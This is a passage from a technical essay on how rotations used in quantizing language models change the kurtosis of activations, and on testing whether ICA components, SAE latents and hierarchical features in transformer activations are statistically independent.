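as $d$ grows. If we call a coordinate's share of the squared length its energy, no coordinate may keep a fixed share of the energy. If one does, its contribution remains a coin flip between two values however many other terms there are, and by Cramér's theorem the sum can't be Gaussian.

The formula for sums turns this into a number. A fair coin flip has an excess kurtosis of −2, so if coordinate $i$ holds a share $w_i$ of the energy,

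$$\kappa = -2\sum_i w_i^2 .$$

This is never positive, so when we draw the signs at random, a rotated coordinate has lighter tails than a Gaussian. The tails get lighter as the original vector becomes more concentrated. The next table is for a vector with 11,008 coordinates, in which one coordinate holds a share $w$ of the energy and the rest behave like Gaussian draws.

| Share of the energy in one coordinate | Excess kurtosis over coordinates, before | Excess kurtosis after, $-2w^2$ |
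|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110 | −0.02 |
| 25% | 690 | −0.13 |
| 50% | 2,750 | −0.5 |
| 90% | 8,910 | −1.62 |

A token's activations can therefore have a very heavy tail before the rotation and look almost exactly Gaussian afterwards, as long as the largest coordinate holds no more than perhaps a quarter of their energy.

The values in the last column describe one rotated coordinate over many draws of the signs. An engineer instead sees all $d$ rotated coordinates under a single draw. The two usually agree when $d$ is large, but not always. For $(3,3,3,3)$ the formula gives −0.5, yet every draw produces either one value of magnitude 6 and three zeros or four values of magnitude 3. Gim and colleagues make the same distinction and treat the Gaussian description of a histogram as an additional assumption.

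### Two peaks in LLaMA2-7B

Gim and colleagues found a token in LLaMA2-7B that violates the condition badly. The vector is the input to the down-projection in the second layer, so it belongs to the hidden layer of the MLP block and not to the residual stream. It has 11,008 coordinates. One of them is 1,510 and holds about 99.85% of the energy. (The previous sections traced where such massive values come from.)

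After a randomized Hadamard rotation, this coordinate adds $1{,}510/\sqrt{11{,}008} \approx 14.4$ to half of the rotated coordinates and subtracts 14.4 from the other half. All the other coordinates together add variation with a standard deviation of about 0.55. The histogram has two narrow clusters, near +14.4 and −14.4, and no values between −13.13 and 13.13.

To find the excess kurtosis of such a mixture, write a rotated coordinate as $Y = aB + sZ$, where $B$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and $Z$ is an independent standard Gaussian. The variance is $a^2+s^2$ and the fourth moment is $a^4 + 6a^2s^2 + 3s^4$, so

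$$\kappa = \frac{a^4+6a^2s^2+3s^4}{(a^2+s^2)^2} - 3 = -\frac{2a^4}{(a^2+s^2)^2}.$$

With $a = 14.4$ and $s = 0.55$, the excess kurtosis over coordinates is −1.99, almost the lowest value any distribution can have. Before the rotation it was about 10,970, almost the highest possible for a vector of this length. The rotation has not brought the distribution any closer to a bell shape.

Excess kurtosis of 0 lies between the two, so if a paper reports only "lower kurtosis" after a rotation, the distribution could be either a bell or two peaks. The mixture has two peaks when $a > s$, meaning one coordinate holds more energy than all the others combined. At $a = s$, the excess kurtosis is −0.5.

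For this token, the individual clusters aren't Gaussian either. A second coordinate, with a value of −46.16, holds about 63% of the energy left after removing the first. It shifts the values within each cluster up or down by another 0.44, so each cluster probably splits in two. Gim and colleagues count an average of 2.4 of these successive splits per affected token in this layer.

A 4-bit quantizer represents the two clusters poorly. Its 16 levels must cover a range of about 31, so they are 2.1 apart, and most of them fall in the empty gap between the clusters. Rounding can move a value by up to 1.04, which is small compared with 14.4 but larger than the variation within a cluster. That variation is all that the other 11,007 coordinates contribute.

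Such tokens are rare in most models. LLaMA2-7B has about one per 2,048 tokens in this layer, and Mistral-7B has about two in its second layer. But in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token to eight small expert networks, they occur in 726 of 16,384 token–expert pairs. The experts' hidden layers have only 768 coordinates, so a much less extreme value can dominate.

The usual size threshold for massive activations poorly predicts which tokens have two peaks after rotation. In the last layer of LLaMA3-8B, about three tokens per sequence meet the threshold, but only 5.1% of them have two peaks. In layer 30 of Mistral-7B, no tokens meet it, although nearly three per sequence have more than half of their energy in one coordinate. The largest coordinate's share of the energy is a better predictor of the rotated histogram's shape.

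*SignRot* flips the signs of the rotated coordinates so that the dominant coordinate adds +14.4 to all of them. The values then lie between 13.13 and 15.63, and asymmetric quantization can place all its levels in that interval. With the same asymmetric quantizer, flipping the signs lowered perplexity on WikiText from 6.16 to 5.88 in LLaMA3-70B but only from 6.06 to 6.05 in LLaMA2-7B. Flipping signs is an orthogonal transformation that turns a histogram with two distant clusters into one with a single cluster, without adding or removing information about the text.

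### Smaller ranges and more Gaussian histograms

There is strong evidence that rotation reduces the largest activation values. In *KurTail*, Akhondzadeh, Bojchevski and colleagues (2025) compared the largest value in each token's activation vector before and after rotation in Llama3-8B. QuaRot's random rotation reduced it for 99.43% of tokens at the input to the attention blocks and 99.96% at the input to the MLP blocks.

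A simple bound explains part of this. Each rotated value is a sum of terms $\pm x_i/\sqrt d$, so its magnitude can't exceed $\sum_i |x_i|/\sqrt d$. Sanjeet, Colbert and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Pushing the Limits of Block Rotations in Post-Training Quantization* and show that the rotation is guaranteed to reduce the range if the mean absolute entry is less than $1/\sqrt d$ times the largest. The bound is 6 for both toy vectors above. The rotation reduces the largest magnitude from 8 to 5 in one vector, but raises it from 3 to 6 in $(3,3,3,3)$, which reaches the bound. In Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, many tokens fail the condition, but the rotation still reduced the range on all the sampled tokens.

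A bound on the largest value only weakly constrains the shape of the distribution. Sanjeet and colleagues also give a version of the bound for random signs, which guarantees with 99% probability that the largest value for the LLaMA2-7B token is below about 78. The actual largest value is 15.6, while Gaussian coordinates with the same energy would have a largest value close to 60. Both values satisfy the bound, though the actual coordinates are less Gaussian and have a smaller range.

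In the same study, Sanjeet and colleagues fitted a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution to the hidden-layer vector of each of 1,024 tokens before rotation. They drew samples from the fits and computed the ratio of the mean absolute entry to the largest one. The ratios from both fits differed substantially from those of the real tokens. This ratio limits the range after rotation, so predicting a rotation's effect from a fitted curve is risky, even if the curve matches most of the histogram.

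To save time, some methods rotate blocks of coordinates separately, so a dominant coordinate spreads only over its own block. If that coordinate holds all the energy, the excess kurtosis across $d$ coordinates after rotation in blocks of $b$ is $d/b - 3$, which is 253 for 8,192 coordinates in blocks of 32. A full Hadamard rotation would give −2. Sanjeet and colleagues rearrange the coordinates first, so that large values don't share a block. With simple rounding to 4 bits in Llama3 1B, this reduced perplexity from about 4,000 to 38 for blocks of 32, the same as with a full rotation.

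In *Any Orthogonal Transform Will Do*, Zeinali, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the range and normality of 144 weight arrays and 240 activation arrays before and after a Hadamard rotation. The arrays came from a transformer that enlarges images, not from a language model. Their measure of normality, the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, is close to 1 when the sorted values line up with those expected from a Gaussian. The effect sizes below are mean changes divided by the standard deviation of the changes.

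| | Reduction in range | Improvement in normality |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Activations | 0.95 | 0.36 |

Rotation moved almost every activation array toward a Gaussian ($p < 10^{-38}$), but the amount varied widely. Random orthogonal matrices and a cosine transform had similar effects. Zeinali and colleagues consider the smaller range of values the main reason that rotation helps, partly because rotating only the activations improved image quality by 0.36 decibels, while rotating only the weights reduced it by 0.22. They caution that the effect of a smaller range is hard to separate from the effect of a more Gaussian shape, since compressing a heavy-tailed range also makes a histogram look more Gaussian. A higher Shapiro–Wilk statistic shows only that a histogram is closer to a Gaussian than it was before.

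Rotation can also make weights less Gaussian. In *Rotate, Clip, and Partition*, Choi, Song and colleagues (2025) studied one key-projection matrix in LLaMA-2 7B and its input activations, in groups of 128 values. Rotation brought the kurtosis of almost all the activation groups to slightly below 0, but it raised the average kurtosis in the weights from about 1 to about 3.75.

The negative kurtosis values are possible only on the scale where a Gaussian scores 0. But Choi and colleagues describe the original weights, with a kurtosis near 1, as having lighter tails than a Gaussian, which is true only on the scale where a Gaussian scores 3. They also describe the kurtosis of the original activations as infinite, although the excess kurtosis of 128 values can't exceed about 123. The weights had also absorbed the scales of the preceding normalization layer, so the rotation may not account for the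 whole increase in their kurtosis. Choi and colleagues chose this matrix because its distribution changed by an unusually large amount. Still, the study shows that a rotation can make the tails of activations lighter while making those of weights heavier. The effect on weights matters for 2-bit weights but not for ICA on activations.

### Why a Gaussian shape is not the goal

*KurTail* (Akhondzadeh et al.) trains the rotation to bring the kurtosis of the activations close to that of a uniform distribution (an excess kurtosis of −1.2) rather than a Gaussian, because evenly spaced quantization levels suit a uniform distribution best. The loss pools all the tokens in a layer. On about 63% of tokens, the largest value was smaller with the trained rotation than with QuaRot's. Perplexity was 15.5% lower than with QuaRot and 2.9% lower than with SpinQuant.

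An excess kurtosis of −1.2 wouldn't prove that the values are uniform. By the formula above, a token whose largest coordinate holds 77% of the energy also has this excess kurtosis after a Hadamard rotation, but its histogram has two peaks.

Xiang and Zhang's experiments show even more clearly that having a Gaussian shape is not the same as quantizing well. They compared randomized Hadamard rotations with random orthogonal matrices, whose entries vary in size. Both reduced quantization error about equally on ordinary tokens. But on tokens with massive activations, the random orthogonal matrix greatly increased the error, while the Hadamard rotation slightly reduced it. They then repeated the test with those tokens, often fewer than one in a thousand, left at 16-bit precision. The table gives perplexity on WikiText with weights, activations and stored keys and values at 4 bits.

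| Model | Orthogonal | Hadamard | Orthogonal, massive tokens at 16 bits | Hadamard, massive tokens at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.68 | 6.37 | 6.30 | 6.30 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7.96 | 6.27 | 6.17 | 6.17 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 6.00 | 5.51 | 5.38 | 5.40 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 10.54 | 8.20 | 7.83 | 7.82 |

The difference between the two rotations disappears once the massive tokens keep their precision, so those tokens account for it.

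An improvement in perplexity after a rotation is no evidence that the activations have become Gaussian, as a simplified case suggests. If a token's activation vector has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 64 and the rest zero, a Hadamard rotation turns every coordinate into +1 or −1, and symmetric quantization represents both exactly. A random orthogonal matrix instead produces 4,096 values that look like draws from a standard Gaussian. The largest has a magnitude of about 3.8, so the 4-bit step is about 0.54 and the typical rounding error is about 0.16. The random rotation makes the vector look Gaussian but gives a larger quantization error than the Hadamard rotation.

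### ICA before and after a rotation

For identifiability, the histogram of coordinates doesn't matter. Treat $x$ as a column vector again and suppose that $x = As$, with independent sources $s$. The rotated activation is

$$y = Rx = (RA)s .$$

The rotation changes the mixing matrix from $A$ to $RA$, which rotates each source's direction along with the data, but it leaves the sources unchanged. The number of Gaussian sources stays the same, so $y$ satisfies the premises of Comon's theorem exactly when $x$ does.

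Whitening doesn't interfere with this. If $x$ has covariance matrix $C$, then $y$ has covariance matrix $RCR^\top$, and the whitened version of $y$ is

$$(RCR^\top)^{-1/2}Rx = RC^{-1/2}R^\top Rx = Rz,$$

where $z = C^{-1/2}x$ is the whitened version of $x$. For any direction $u$, the projection of $Rz$ onto $Ru$ equals the projection of $z$ onto $u$ on every single token. Whatever measure of non-Gaussianity an ICA algorithm maximizes, it has the same values and the same maxima before and after the rotation. This holds exactly for a finite sample too, because the sample covariance matrix turns in the same way. The spurious kurtosis that a search finds in a small sample is also unchanged.

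Three examples of activations with 1,000 coordinates show how little the pooled kurtosis reveals. In the first, each coordinate is an independent Laplace source. The second is the earlier Gaussian example in which one coordinate has a standard deviation of 20 and the others 1. In the third, independent Gaussian entries are all multiplied by the same random factor, either 1 or 2. The rotation in each example is a Hadamard matrix.

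| Activations | Pooled excess kurtosis before | After | Sources that ICA can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Laplace sources | 3 | 0.003 | All 1,000 |
| Gaussian with one large coordinate | 244 | 0 | None |
| Gaussian entries with a shared factor | 1.08 | 1.08 | None |

After the rotation, the first two kinds of data have almost the same pooled kurtosis, although ICA can recover everything from one and nothing from the other.

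The Laplace row also shows that measuring kurtosis over tokens can miss non-Gaussianity if only the rotated coordinates are measured. Each rotated coordinate is a sum of 1,000 equally weighted sources, so its excess kurtosis over tokens is 0.003, and it would pass a normality test at most sample sizes. But the excess kurtosis is still 3 along the directions to which the rotation maps the original axes, so the activations are no closer to jointly Gaussian than before.

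*KurTail* comes closest to running ICA in reverse, because it trains a rotation to lower kurtosis, which tends to mix heavy-tailed sources together. But the trained rotation is a fixed orthogonal matrix, so running ICA on the rotated activations will find the same components.

This invariance does not extend to methods that give meaning to individual coordinates. GIN, for example, tests relations between chosen observed variables. If the analyst uses the first three coordinates as those variables, a rotation replaces them with three different mixtures of coordinates, so the test result can change. The result stays the same if the analyst instead uses projections onto three chosen directions and rotates those directions with the data.

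### Random signs and varying tokens

The central limit argument for rotated activations applies to a fixed token with randomly varying signs. Narita and Sato's probability of $1-\delta$ is also over the signs. But a rotated model draws the signs once and uses them for all its tokens, so only the text varies afterward. ICA requires this variation across tokens with the signs fixed.

If the model instead drew new signs for every token, each coordinate would also look more Gaussian over tokens, because the signs would add fresh randomness. But the mixing matrix $RA$, which is constant under a single fixed rotation, would then vary from token to token. This would violate the first premise of the ICA model, and an analyst who didn't know the signs could not undo the rotations.

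A massive activation shows how different the two kinds of randomness are. Suppose that one coordinate out of 4,096 has a value of 2,557 on one token in 4,096, and that all other values are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5. Before the rotation, that coordinate has an excess kurtosis over tokens of about 4,090, and all the others have 0. A Hadamard rotation adds $2{,}557/64 \approx 40$ to about half of the coordinates of the massive token and subtracts 40 from the rest. Since the signs are fixed, a given coordinate moves in the same direction every time such a token appears. This jump accounts for about 61% of the coordinate's variance over tokens, so by the formula for sums its excess kurtosis over tokens is

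$$0.61^2 \times 4{,}091 \approx 1{,}500 .$$

The rotation has spread the heavy tail from one coordinate to all 4,096. Within a single ordinary token, the coordinate values still look Gaussian, while those of the massive token have two peaks and an excess kurtosis near −2. Someone who measured kurtosis only over coordinates would conclude that the outliers were gone, although every coordinate now has a very heavy tail over tokens.

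Without the massive tokens, the rotated coordinates may well look nearly Gaussian across tokens. A randomized Hadamard rotation does not depend on the data, so its coordinates behave much like the random directions in the previous section, and a near-Gaussian result is equally weak evidence against sparse sources.

An analyst can use the invariance to check the software by running ICA on both $x$ and $Rx$. The test needs activations saved before quantization, since rounding adds noise that no rotation can remove. Each component of $x$ should have a counterpart in $Rx$ with the same scores on every token, up to sign and order. If some components have no counterpart, the algorithm has probably stopped at different local maxima, or the sample is too small to determine those directions. Either problem would make the components unreliable in the original coordinates too. A perfect match shows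 only that the search is reproducible. The components could still depend on one another, because rotating the activations doesn't remove dependence between components.

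## Testing whether the non-Gaussian components are independent

ICA returns components whether or not the data contain independent sources, so an analyst has to test afterwards whether the components are independent. Let $S_i$ be a token's score on component $i$, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Correlation cannot test this, because whitening forces $\mathbb{E}(S_iS_j) = 0$ for every pair in any dataset.

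Even versions of ICA that do not force their outputs to be uncorrelated can hide a correlation between the sources. In *Simultaneous Estimation of Non-Gaussian Components and their Correlation Structure*, Sasaki, Gutmann and colleagues (2015) generated two non-Gaussian sources with a correlation of 0.499 and ran one of these versions on them. Its outputs had a correlation of 0.01. A method that allows for correlated sources gave 0.472.

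### The higher-order correlation

The simplest useful test looks at the squares of the scores. The higher-order correlation of two components is

$$\mathbb{E}(S_i^2S_j^2) = 1 + \operatorname{cov}(S_i^2, S_j^2).$$

If two components are independent, their higher-order correlation equals $\mathbb{E}(S_i^2)\,\mathbb{E}(S_j^2) = 1$. A value above 1 means that the two scores tend to be far from 0 on the same tokens, whatever their signs. A value below 1 means that when one score is far from 0, the other tends to be close to 0. The two coin flips from the earlier example, rotated by 45 degrees, have a higher-order correlation of 0, because whenever one component is nonzero, the other is 0.

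For two rare on/off features, the higher-order correlation is almost exactly the number of tokens on which both are active, divided by the number expected by chance. This also shows how many tokens the test needs. Two features that are each active on 0.1% of tokens overlap by chance about once in a million tokens, so a count of 0 or 2 tells us very little. For independent components with excess kurtosis $\kappa_i$ and $\kappa_j$ and $T$ independent tokens, the standard error is

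$$\sqrt{\frac{(\kappa_i+3)(\kappa_j+3)-1}{T}} .$$

With a million tokens, this is about 0.03 for two components with an excess kurtosis of 24, but about 1 for the two rare features.

This test can reject independence but can't prove it, because dependent components can also have a higher-order correlation of 1. For example, if a component takes only the values −1 and +1, its square is always 1, so its higher-order correlation with every other component is 1, however strongly they depend on each other.

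It also matters which tokens one uses. For any $m$ whitened components with score vector $z$,

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}(S_i^4) + \sum_{i\neq j}\mathbb{E}(S_i^2S_j^2) = \mathbb{E}\,|z|^4 ,$$

and a rotation leaves the right-hand side unchanged. An algorithm that maximizes total kurtosis therefore minimizes the average higher-order correlation on the tokens used for fitting. An analyst should compute the test on held-out documents, and should look at individual pairs too, since values above and below 1 can cancel in the average.

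### Related meanings in word embeddings

The most direct evidence comes from word embeddings, which store one fixed vector per word. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2024) applied ICA to 300-dimensional embeddings of 253,854 words. One component responds to words such as "dishes" and "sauce", and another to "beer" and "brewing". The higher-order correlation between these two components is 1.927, compared with 0.990 between the food component and one for words such as "statesman" and "philosopher".

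To check that this pattern is general, Oyama and colleagues listed the top five words of each of 100 components. They paired each component's list with that of the component with which it had the highest higher-order correlation, and with that of a random component from the bottom 30%. GPT-4o mini rated the first pair more closely related in meaning in 69.0% of comparisons and the second in 27.0%, with the rest undecided. When the fifth most correlated component replaced the most correlated one, the figures were 56.5% and 40.5%. The dependence therefore reflects meaning to some extent, although the ratings came only from a language model.

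A few extreme words don't explain the high values. For example, one component represents DNA and proteins and another represents acids, and their higher-order correlation is 2.323. Words such as "ribose" score highly on both, but the six words that contribute most account for only about 5% of the correlation's excess over 1.

These results don't carry over directly to transformer activations. Static embeddings have no context, and this average counts every word in the vocabulary once, whereas a sample of tokens counts common words many times. Liu and Han give a similar hint of dependence in the token embeddings of Qwen 3.5 2B Base, where "brother" and "sister" both activate components labeled as friends, sons, daughters and parents. They evaluate contextual activations for kurtosis, interpretability, probing and editing, but don't measure dependence between components.

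### SAE latents that fire together

SAEs provide evidence from contextual activations. Nothing forces their latents to be uncorrelated, so ordinary correlation is informative here. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, recorded which latents of an SAE fired on 35 million tokens, using the residual stream of GPT-2 large at layer 20. For two latents that fire on $N_i$ and $N_j$ of $n$ tokens, and together on $N_{ij}$, the phi coefficient is

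$$\varphi = \frac{nN_{ij} - N_iN_j}{\sqrt{N_i(n-N_i)\,N_j(n-N_j)}} ,$$

which is the ordinary correlation of two on/off variables. Over about 209 million pairs, the average of $|\varphi|$ was 0.00227.

Correlations between rare variables can be small even when the dependence is strong, so an average $|\varphi|$ of 0.00227 is not necessarily negligible. The SAE has 20,480 latents, of which about 64 are active per token. If all were equally common, each would fire on 0.31% of tokens. A pair with $\varphi$ = 0.00227 would then fire together about 1.7 times as often as expected by chance, while a pair that never fired together would have $\varphi$ = −0.0031. If both latents and tokens were independent, sampling error alone would give an average $|\varphi|$ of about 0.00013. The tokens are not independent, but that is unlikely to explain a 17-fold difference. The average doesn't show how much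 of the dependence comes from latents that fire together and how much from latents that exclude each other.

Levinson also trained an SAE with a penalty on decoder directions that are easy to reconstruct from a small shared dictionary. This lowered the average $|\varphi|$ by 7.5%, but four other ordinary SAEs averaged about 0.00215, only about 2% above the penalized SAE. A stronger penalty raised $|\varphi|$. Most of the dependence remained, as one would expect if it comes from the text.

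### Controlling the correlation between concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (December 2025), Mueller, Lee and colleagues deliberately varied the dependence between concepts. They generated 382,884 sentences from a grammar with four known concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain. This let them control how often, for example, positive sentiment and scientific subject matter occurred together. They kept the language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, fixed and changed only the sentences used to train SAEs and probes (supervised classifiers).

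Probes and one type of SAE identified the concepts about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5 between concepts. Above that, most methods deteriorated, including the supervised ones. Moderate dependence therefore doesn't prevent an analyst from finding concepts, at least with methods that don't assume independence. The experiments did not include ICA, and they used four concepts from an artificial grammar, which is far simpler than ordinary text.

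In ICA, a higher-order correlation between components depends on both the model and the sample of text. Even if a fixed network always represents sentiment and domain along the same two directions, whether they are independent sources depends on which sentences the analyst feeds it.

Mueller and colleagues also edited individual SAE features and measured the effect on each concept near the model's output. On average, editing a concept's own feature changed that concept only 0.2 to 0.4 times as much as editing all the other concepts' features did in total, even when the concepts were almost uncorrelated in the training sentences. However, the effects of editing two features at once were almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. Such interference between features neither implies statistical dependence nor follows from it, because interference depends on what later layers do with an edited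 activation, whereas ICA's premise is about which values occur together in unedited activations.

Perpendicular directions are not evidence of independence either. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes a transformer trained on sequences from a chain of five simple hidden processes. It reports that such networks learn to represent hidden factors in separate, perpendicular subspaces, and that this can happen even when some factors depend on others.

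### Gaussian vectors of varying length

Shared variation in length is the simplest way for activations to be non-Gaussian without independent sources. Let $g$ be a vector of $d$ independent standard Gaussian entries, and let

$$z = r g ,$$

where $r$ is a positive random factor, independent of $g$, with $\mathbb{E}(r^2) = 1$. The projection of $z$ onto any direction is $r$ times a standard Gaussian, so its variance is 1 and its fourth moment is $3\,\mathbb{E}(r^4)$. For every direction and every pair of perpendicular directions, it follows that

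$$\kappa = 3\,[\mathbb{E}(r^4) - 1], \qquad \mathbb{E}(S_i^2S_j^2) = \mathbb{E}(r^4).$$

In the earlier example with a factor of 1 or 2, rescaling gives $\mathbb{E}(r^4) = 1.36$, so every pair has a higher-order correlation of 1.36.

ICA has no rotation to find here, because the density of $z$ depends only on the length of $z$. Maxwell showed that such a distribution has independent components only if it is Gaussian. If a smooth density of this kind had independent components, its log would be a sum of separate functions of $z_1^2, \dots, z_d^2$. The log density is also a function of $z_1^2 + \dots + z_d^2$ alone, so it would have to be linear in that sum, which makes the distribution Gaussian.

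The audited ICA components from GPT-2 Small have a median excess kurtosis of about 24. If a shared length alone were responsible, the two formulas imply that every pair would have a higher-order correlation of about 9 and all components would have the same kurtosis. Their kurtosis varies widely, so a shared length can't be the whole explanation.

A shared length could still explain part of the dependence. If independent sources $s_i$ all share the factor $r$, then every pair has a higher-order correlation of $\mathbb{E}(r^4)$, and the excess kurtosis of each component rises from $\kappa_i$ to $(\kappa_i + 3)\,\mathbb{E}(r^4) - 3$. With $\mathbb{E}(r^4) = 1.36$, a Laplace source would go from 3 to 5.2. Finding most pairs near 1.36 rather than 1 would suggest a shared length. In the word embeddings of Oyama and colleagues, some pairs are close to 1 and others close to 2, which a single shared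 factor doesn't produce.

A direct check is to whiten the activations, divide each vector by its length, multiply by $\sqrt d$ and repeat the measurements. If only the length was non-Gaussian, the rescaled vectors are spread evenly over a sphere. Every projection then has an excess kurtosis of $-6/(d+2)$, and every pair of components has a higher-order correlation of $d/(d+2)$. For 768 components, these values are −0.008 and 0.997. Any heavy tails that remain must come from the directions of the vectors. *Iterative Gaussianization* (2016) describes a similar operation that gives the whitened vectors the lengths that Gaussian vectors would have. This makes elliptically symmetric data (a linear transformation of spherically symmetric data) exactly Gaussian, but it fails on radar images.

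Dividing by length can make independent sources look dependent. Suppose there are 768 independent whitened components, one of which is on for 0.1% of tokens. On those tokens its score is about 31.6, so it adds about 999 to a squared length that is otherwise about 767. Dividing by the length therefore shrinks every component by about a third, but only on those tokens. This lowers the higher-order correlation between the sparse source and any other component from 1 to about 0.43. The normalized data should therefore be used only to check whether heavy tails survive, and tests of independence should use the original scores.

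In ICA Lens, Liu and Han divide each activation by its length before whitening, so their row normalization is not the same check. The length of a raw activation depends mostly on the few coordinates with large values, so the whitened vectors can still vary in length. Row normalization also discards the information in the raw length, as they acknowledge, though their components remained useful without it.

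### The precedent of natural images

Researchers who study images had to deal with this problem long before transformers existed. ICA on small patches of photographs finds filters that respond to edges at particular orientations, much like cells in the visual cortex. This encouraged the view that edges are the independent components of images. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2008), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, measured how much dependence these filters remove. Their main quantity is the multi-information,

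$$I(y) = \sum_k h(y_k) - h(y),$$

where $h$ is entropy. It is 0 only if all components of $y$ are independent. The joint entropy $h(y)$ is very hard to estimate, but a rotation doesn't change it, so two rotations of whitened data differ only in the sum of the individual entropies. That sum is easy to estimate.

By this measure, ICA removed only about 3% more dependence than a random choice of uncorrelated components. A spherically symmetric model with two parameters and no preferred filters fitted the images better than the ICA model. *$L_p$-nested symmetric distributions* (2010) also cites studies in which adjusting the vectors' lengths reduced dependence more than linear ICA.

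The filters were meaningful and reproducible but still far from independent. The same could be true of ICA components in a language model, so clear labels don't show that the components are independent. To make the same comparison on activations, an analyst can sum the entropies of the ICA components on held-out tokens, then subtract that total from the total for a random rotation of the same whitened data. The difference measures how much dependence ICA has removed, but not how much remains.

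Images also show that one dataset can mix both kinds of structure. *Density Modeling of Images using a Generalized Normalization Transformation* (2015) compares pairs of image coefficients at different distances. ICA reduced the dependence within very close pairs but not within more distant ones. Some pairs were elliptically symmetric and others were closer to independent, and neither ICA nor changing the vectors' length could describe both. Testing many pairs of components is therefore worthwhile, since a few examples could all be of one kind.

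### Clusters of activations

Activations may also fall into clusters, each with its own center. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, model the residual stream this way, with a mixture of factor analyzers. An activation in cluster $k$ is

$$x = \mu_k + W_k v + \epsilon ,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the center, $v$ is a vector of ten independent standard Gaussians, $W_k$ is a matrix whose columns give the main directions of variation inside the cluster, and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise. They fitted models with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 clusters to 100 million activations from two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some clusters are narrow, such as one for the word "in", while others cover a broad theme such as films or emotions. Gemma's clusters mostly follow individual tokens, especially in the larger models, whereas most of Llama's remain broad even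 with 32,000 clusters.

Each cluster is Gaussian, but the mixture is not. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common, tight clusters with centers in unrelated positions. The variable that is 1 in one cluster and 0 elsewhere has an excess kurtosis of about 995, and ICA can find a direction for nearly every cluster. These components would be sparse, reproducible and easy to label, but not independent, because every token belongs to exactly one cluster.

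The pairwise test would probably miss the dependence between components that mark clusters, where exactly one component is active on each token. Suppose there are 1,000 components, each active on 0.1% of tokens. If they were independent, each pair would be active together on one token in a million, so finding no overlap is unremarkable. Counting the active components on each token works much better, because independence would leave 37% of tokens with none active and 26% with two or more.

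Word detectors have this problem because the current token can't be two different words. In the audit by Liu and Han, 54 of the 150 components responded mainly to a particular word. Two such components will rarely be strong on the same token, unless attention has carried forward information about an earlier word.

But clusters don't always rule out independent sources. Ten independent coin flips have 1,024 possible combinations, and if each flip moves the activation along its own direction, they produce 1,024 clusters. The centers of these clusters span only ten dimensions, whereas 1,024 centers in unrelated positions would span up to 1,023. Whether clusters rule out independent sources therefore depends on how their centers are arranged.

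Within a cluster, the data are Gaussian, so they determine the subspace spanned by the columns of $W_k$ but not the individual axes. Shafran and colleagues therefore treat the subspace as meaningful, rather than its axes. Yet when people and a language model judged whether individual axes were semantic or syntactic, they rarely chose the option "no pattern". If axes that the data don't determine still look interpretable, then finding an interpretable direction is weak evidence that it corresponds to an identifiable source.

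The study's evidence that activations are a mixture of Gaussians is that the clusters make sense to readers and that moving an activation toward a cluster's center usually steers the model better than an SAE feature does. This doesn't establish the claim, because a mixture of 32,000 Gaussians can approximate many other distributions, including one built from sparse independent sources. A more direct test would compare how well the mixture and an ICA model predict held-out activations.

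### Parent and child features

Hierarchy produces a stronger kind of dependence. Let $P$ be 1 on French text and 0 elsewhere, and let $C$ be 1 on French legal text and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the parent $P$ is active on 1% of tokens and the child $C$ on 0.2%. The child is active only when the parent is, so only three states are possible. The last column gives the residual after regressing the child on the parent.

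| State | Share of tokens | $P$ | $C$ | $C - 0.2P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither active | 99% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent only | 0.8% | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Both active | 0.2% | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

The covariance is $0.002 - 0.01 \times 0.002 = 0.00198$, and the variances are 0.0099 and 0.001996, so the correlation is

$$\frac{0.00198}{\sqrt{0.0099 \times 0.001996}} \approx 0.45 .$$

The two components are active together 100 times as often as expected by chance. Both are far from Gaussian, with excess kurtoses of 95 and 495, so judged by kurtosis alone they would be excellent candidates for sources.

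No invertible change of coordinates, even a nonlinear one, can make these two variables independent. They have only three possible combinations of values, and an invertible map preserves that number. Two independent variables that each take at least two values have at least four possible combinations.

ICA still returns two components. In this example, an algorithm that maximizes kurtosis returns almost exactly $C$ and $P - C$, because these are nearly uncorrelated and have very heavy tails. The second component responds to French text that is not legal, so neither component is the parent. The correlation between parent and child was 0.45, while the correlation between the two components is about −0.004. If the components were independent, they would coincide about 16 times in a million tokens, but they never do. The higher-order correlation is therefore close to 0, which reveals the dependence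 but suggests two mutually exclusive features rather than a parent and its child.

SAEs can make the same substitution. *A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrates it with four artificial features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one feature (the child) could be active only if another (the parent) was, the child's latent came to include the parent's direction as well, and the parent's latent stayed off whenever the child was active. This lowers the sparsity penalty because the SAE reconstructs the input equally well with one fewer active latent. Co-firing statistics such as Levinson's can therefore understate how much the underlying features depend on one another.

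Siblings depend on each other too. If French text has a second child, also active on 20% of the parent's tokens and independent of the first within French text, the two children are active together 100 times as often as they would be if they were independent across all text. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) studies this effect in transformers trained on tree-structured data. It splits the correlation between activations at different positions into contributions from single hidden variables and from pairs of different variables. Two different variables correlate through their lowest common ancestor in the tree.

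LiNGAM doesn't fit the hierarchy, even though it allows variables to cause one another and requires only the noise to be independent. Regressing the child on the parent leaves the residual $C - 0.2P$, which is always 0 when the parent is off and varies when the parent is on. The residual is uncorrelated with $P$, as regression guarantees, but their higher-order correlation is 99, and it would be 1 if they were independent. Regressing the parent on the child also leaves a dependent residual, which is constant when the child is on and varies when the child is off. Since neither residual is independent, the regressions can't be used to tell which variable is the parent.

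GIN fails for the same reason. Suppose that an analyst observes $x_1 = P + e_1$, $x_2 = C + e_2$ and $x_3 = P + e_3$, with independent noise terms. The combination uncorrelated with $x_3$ is

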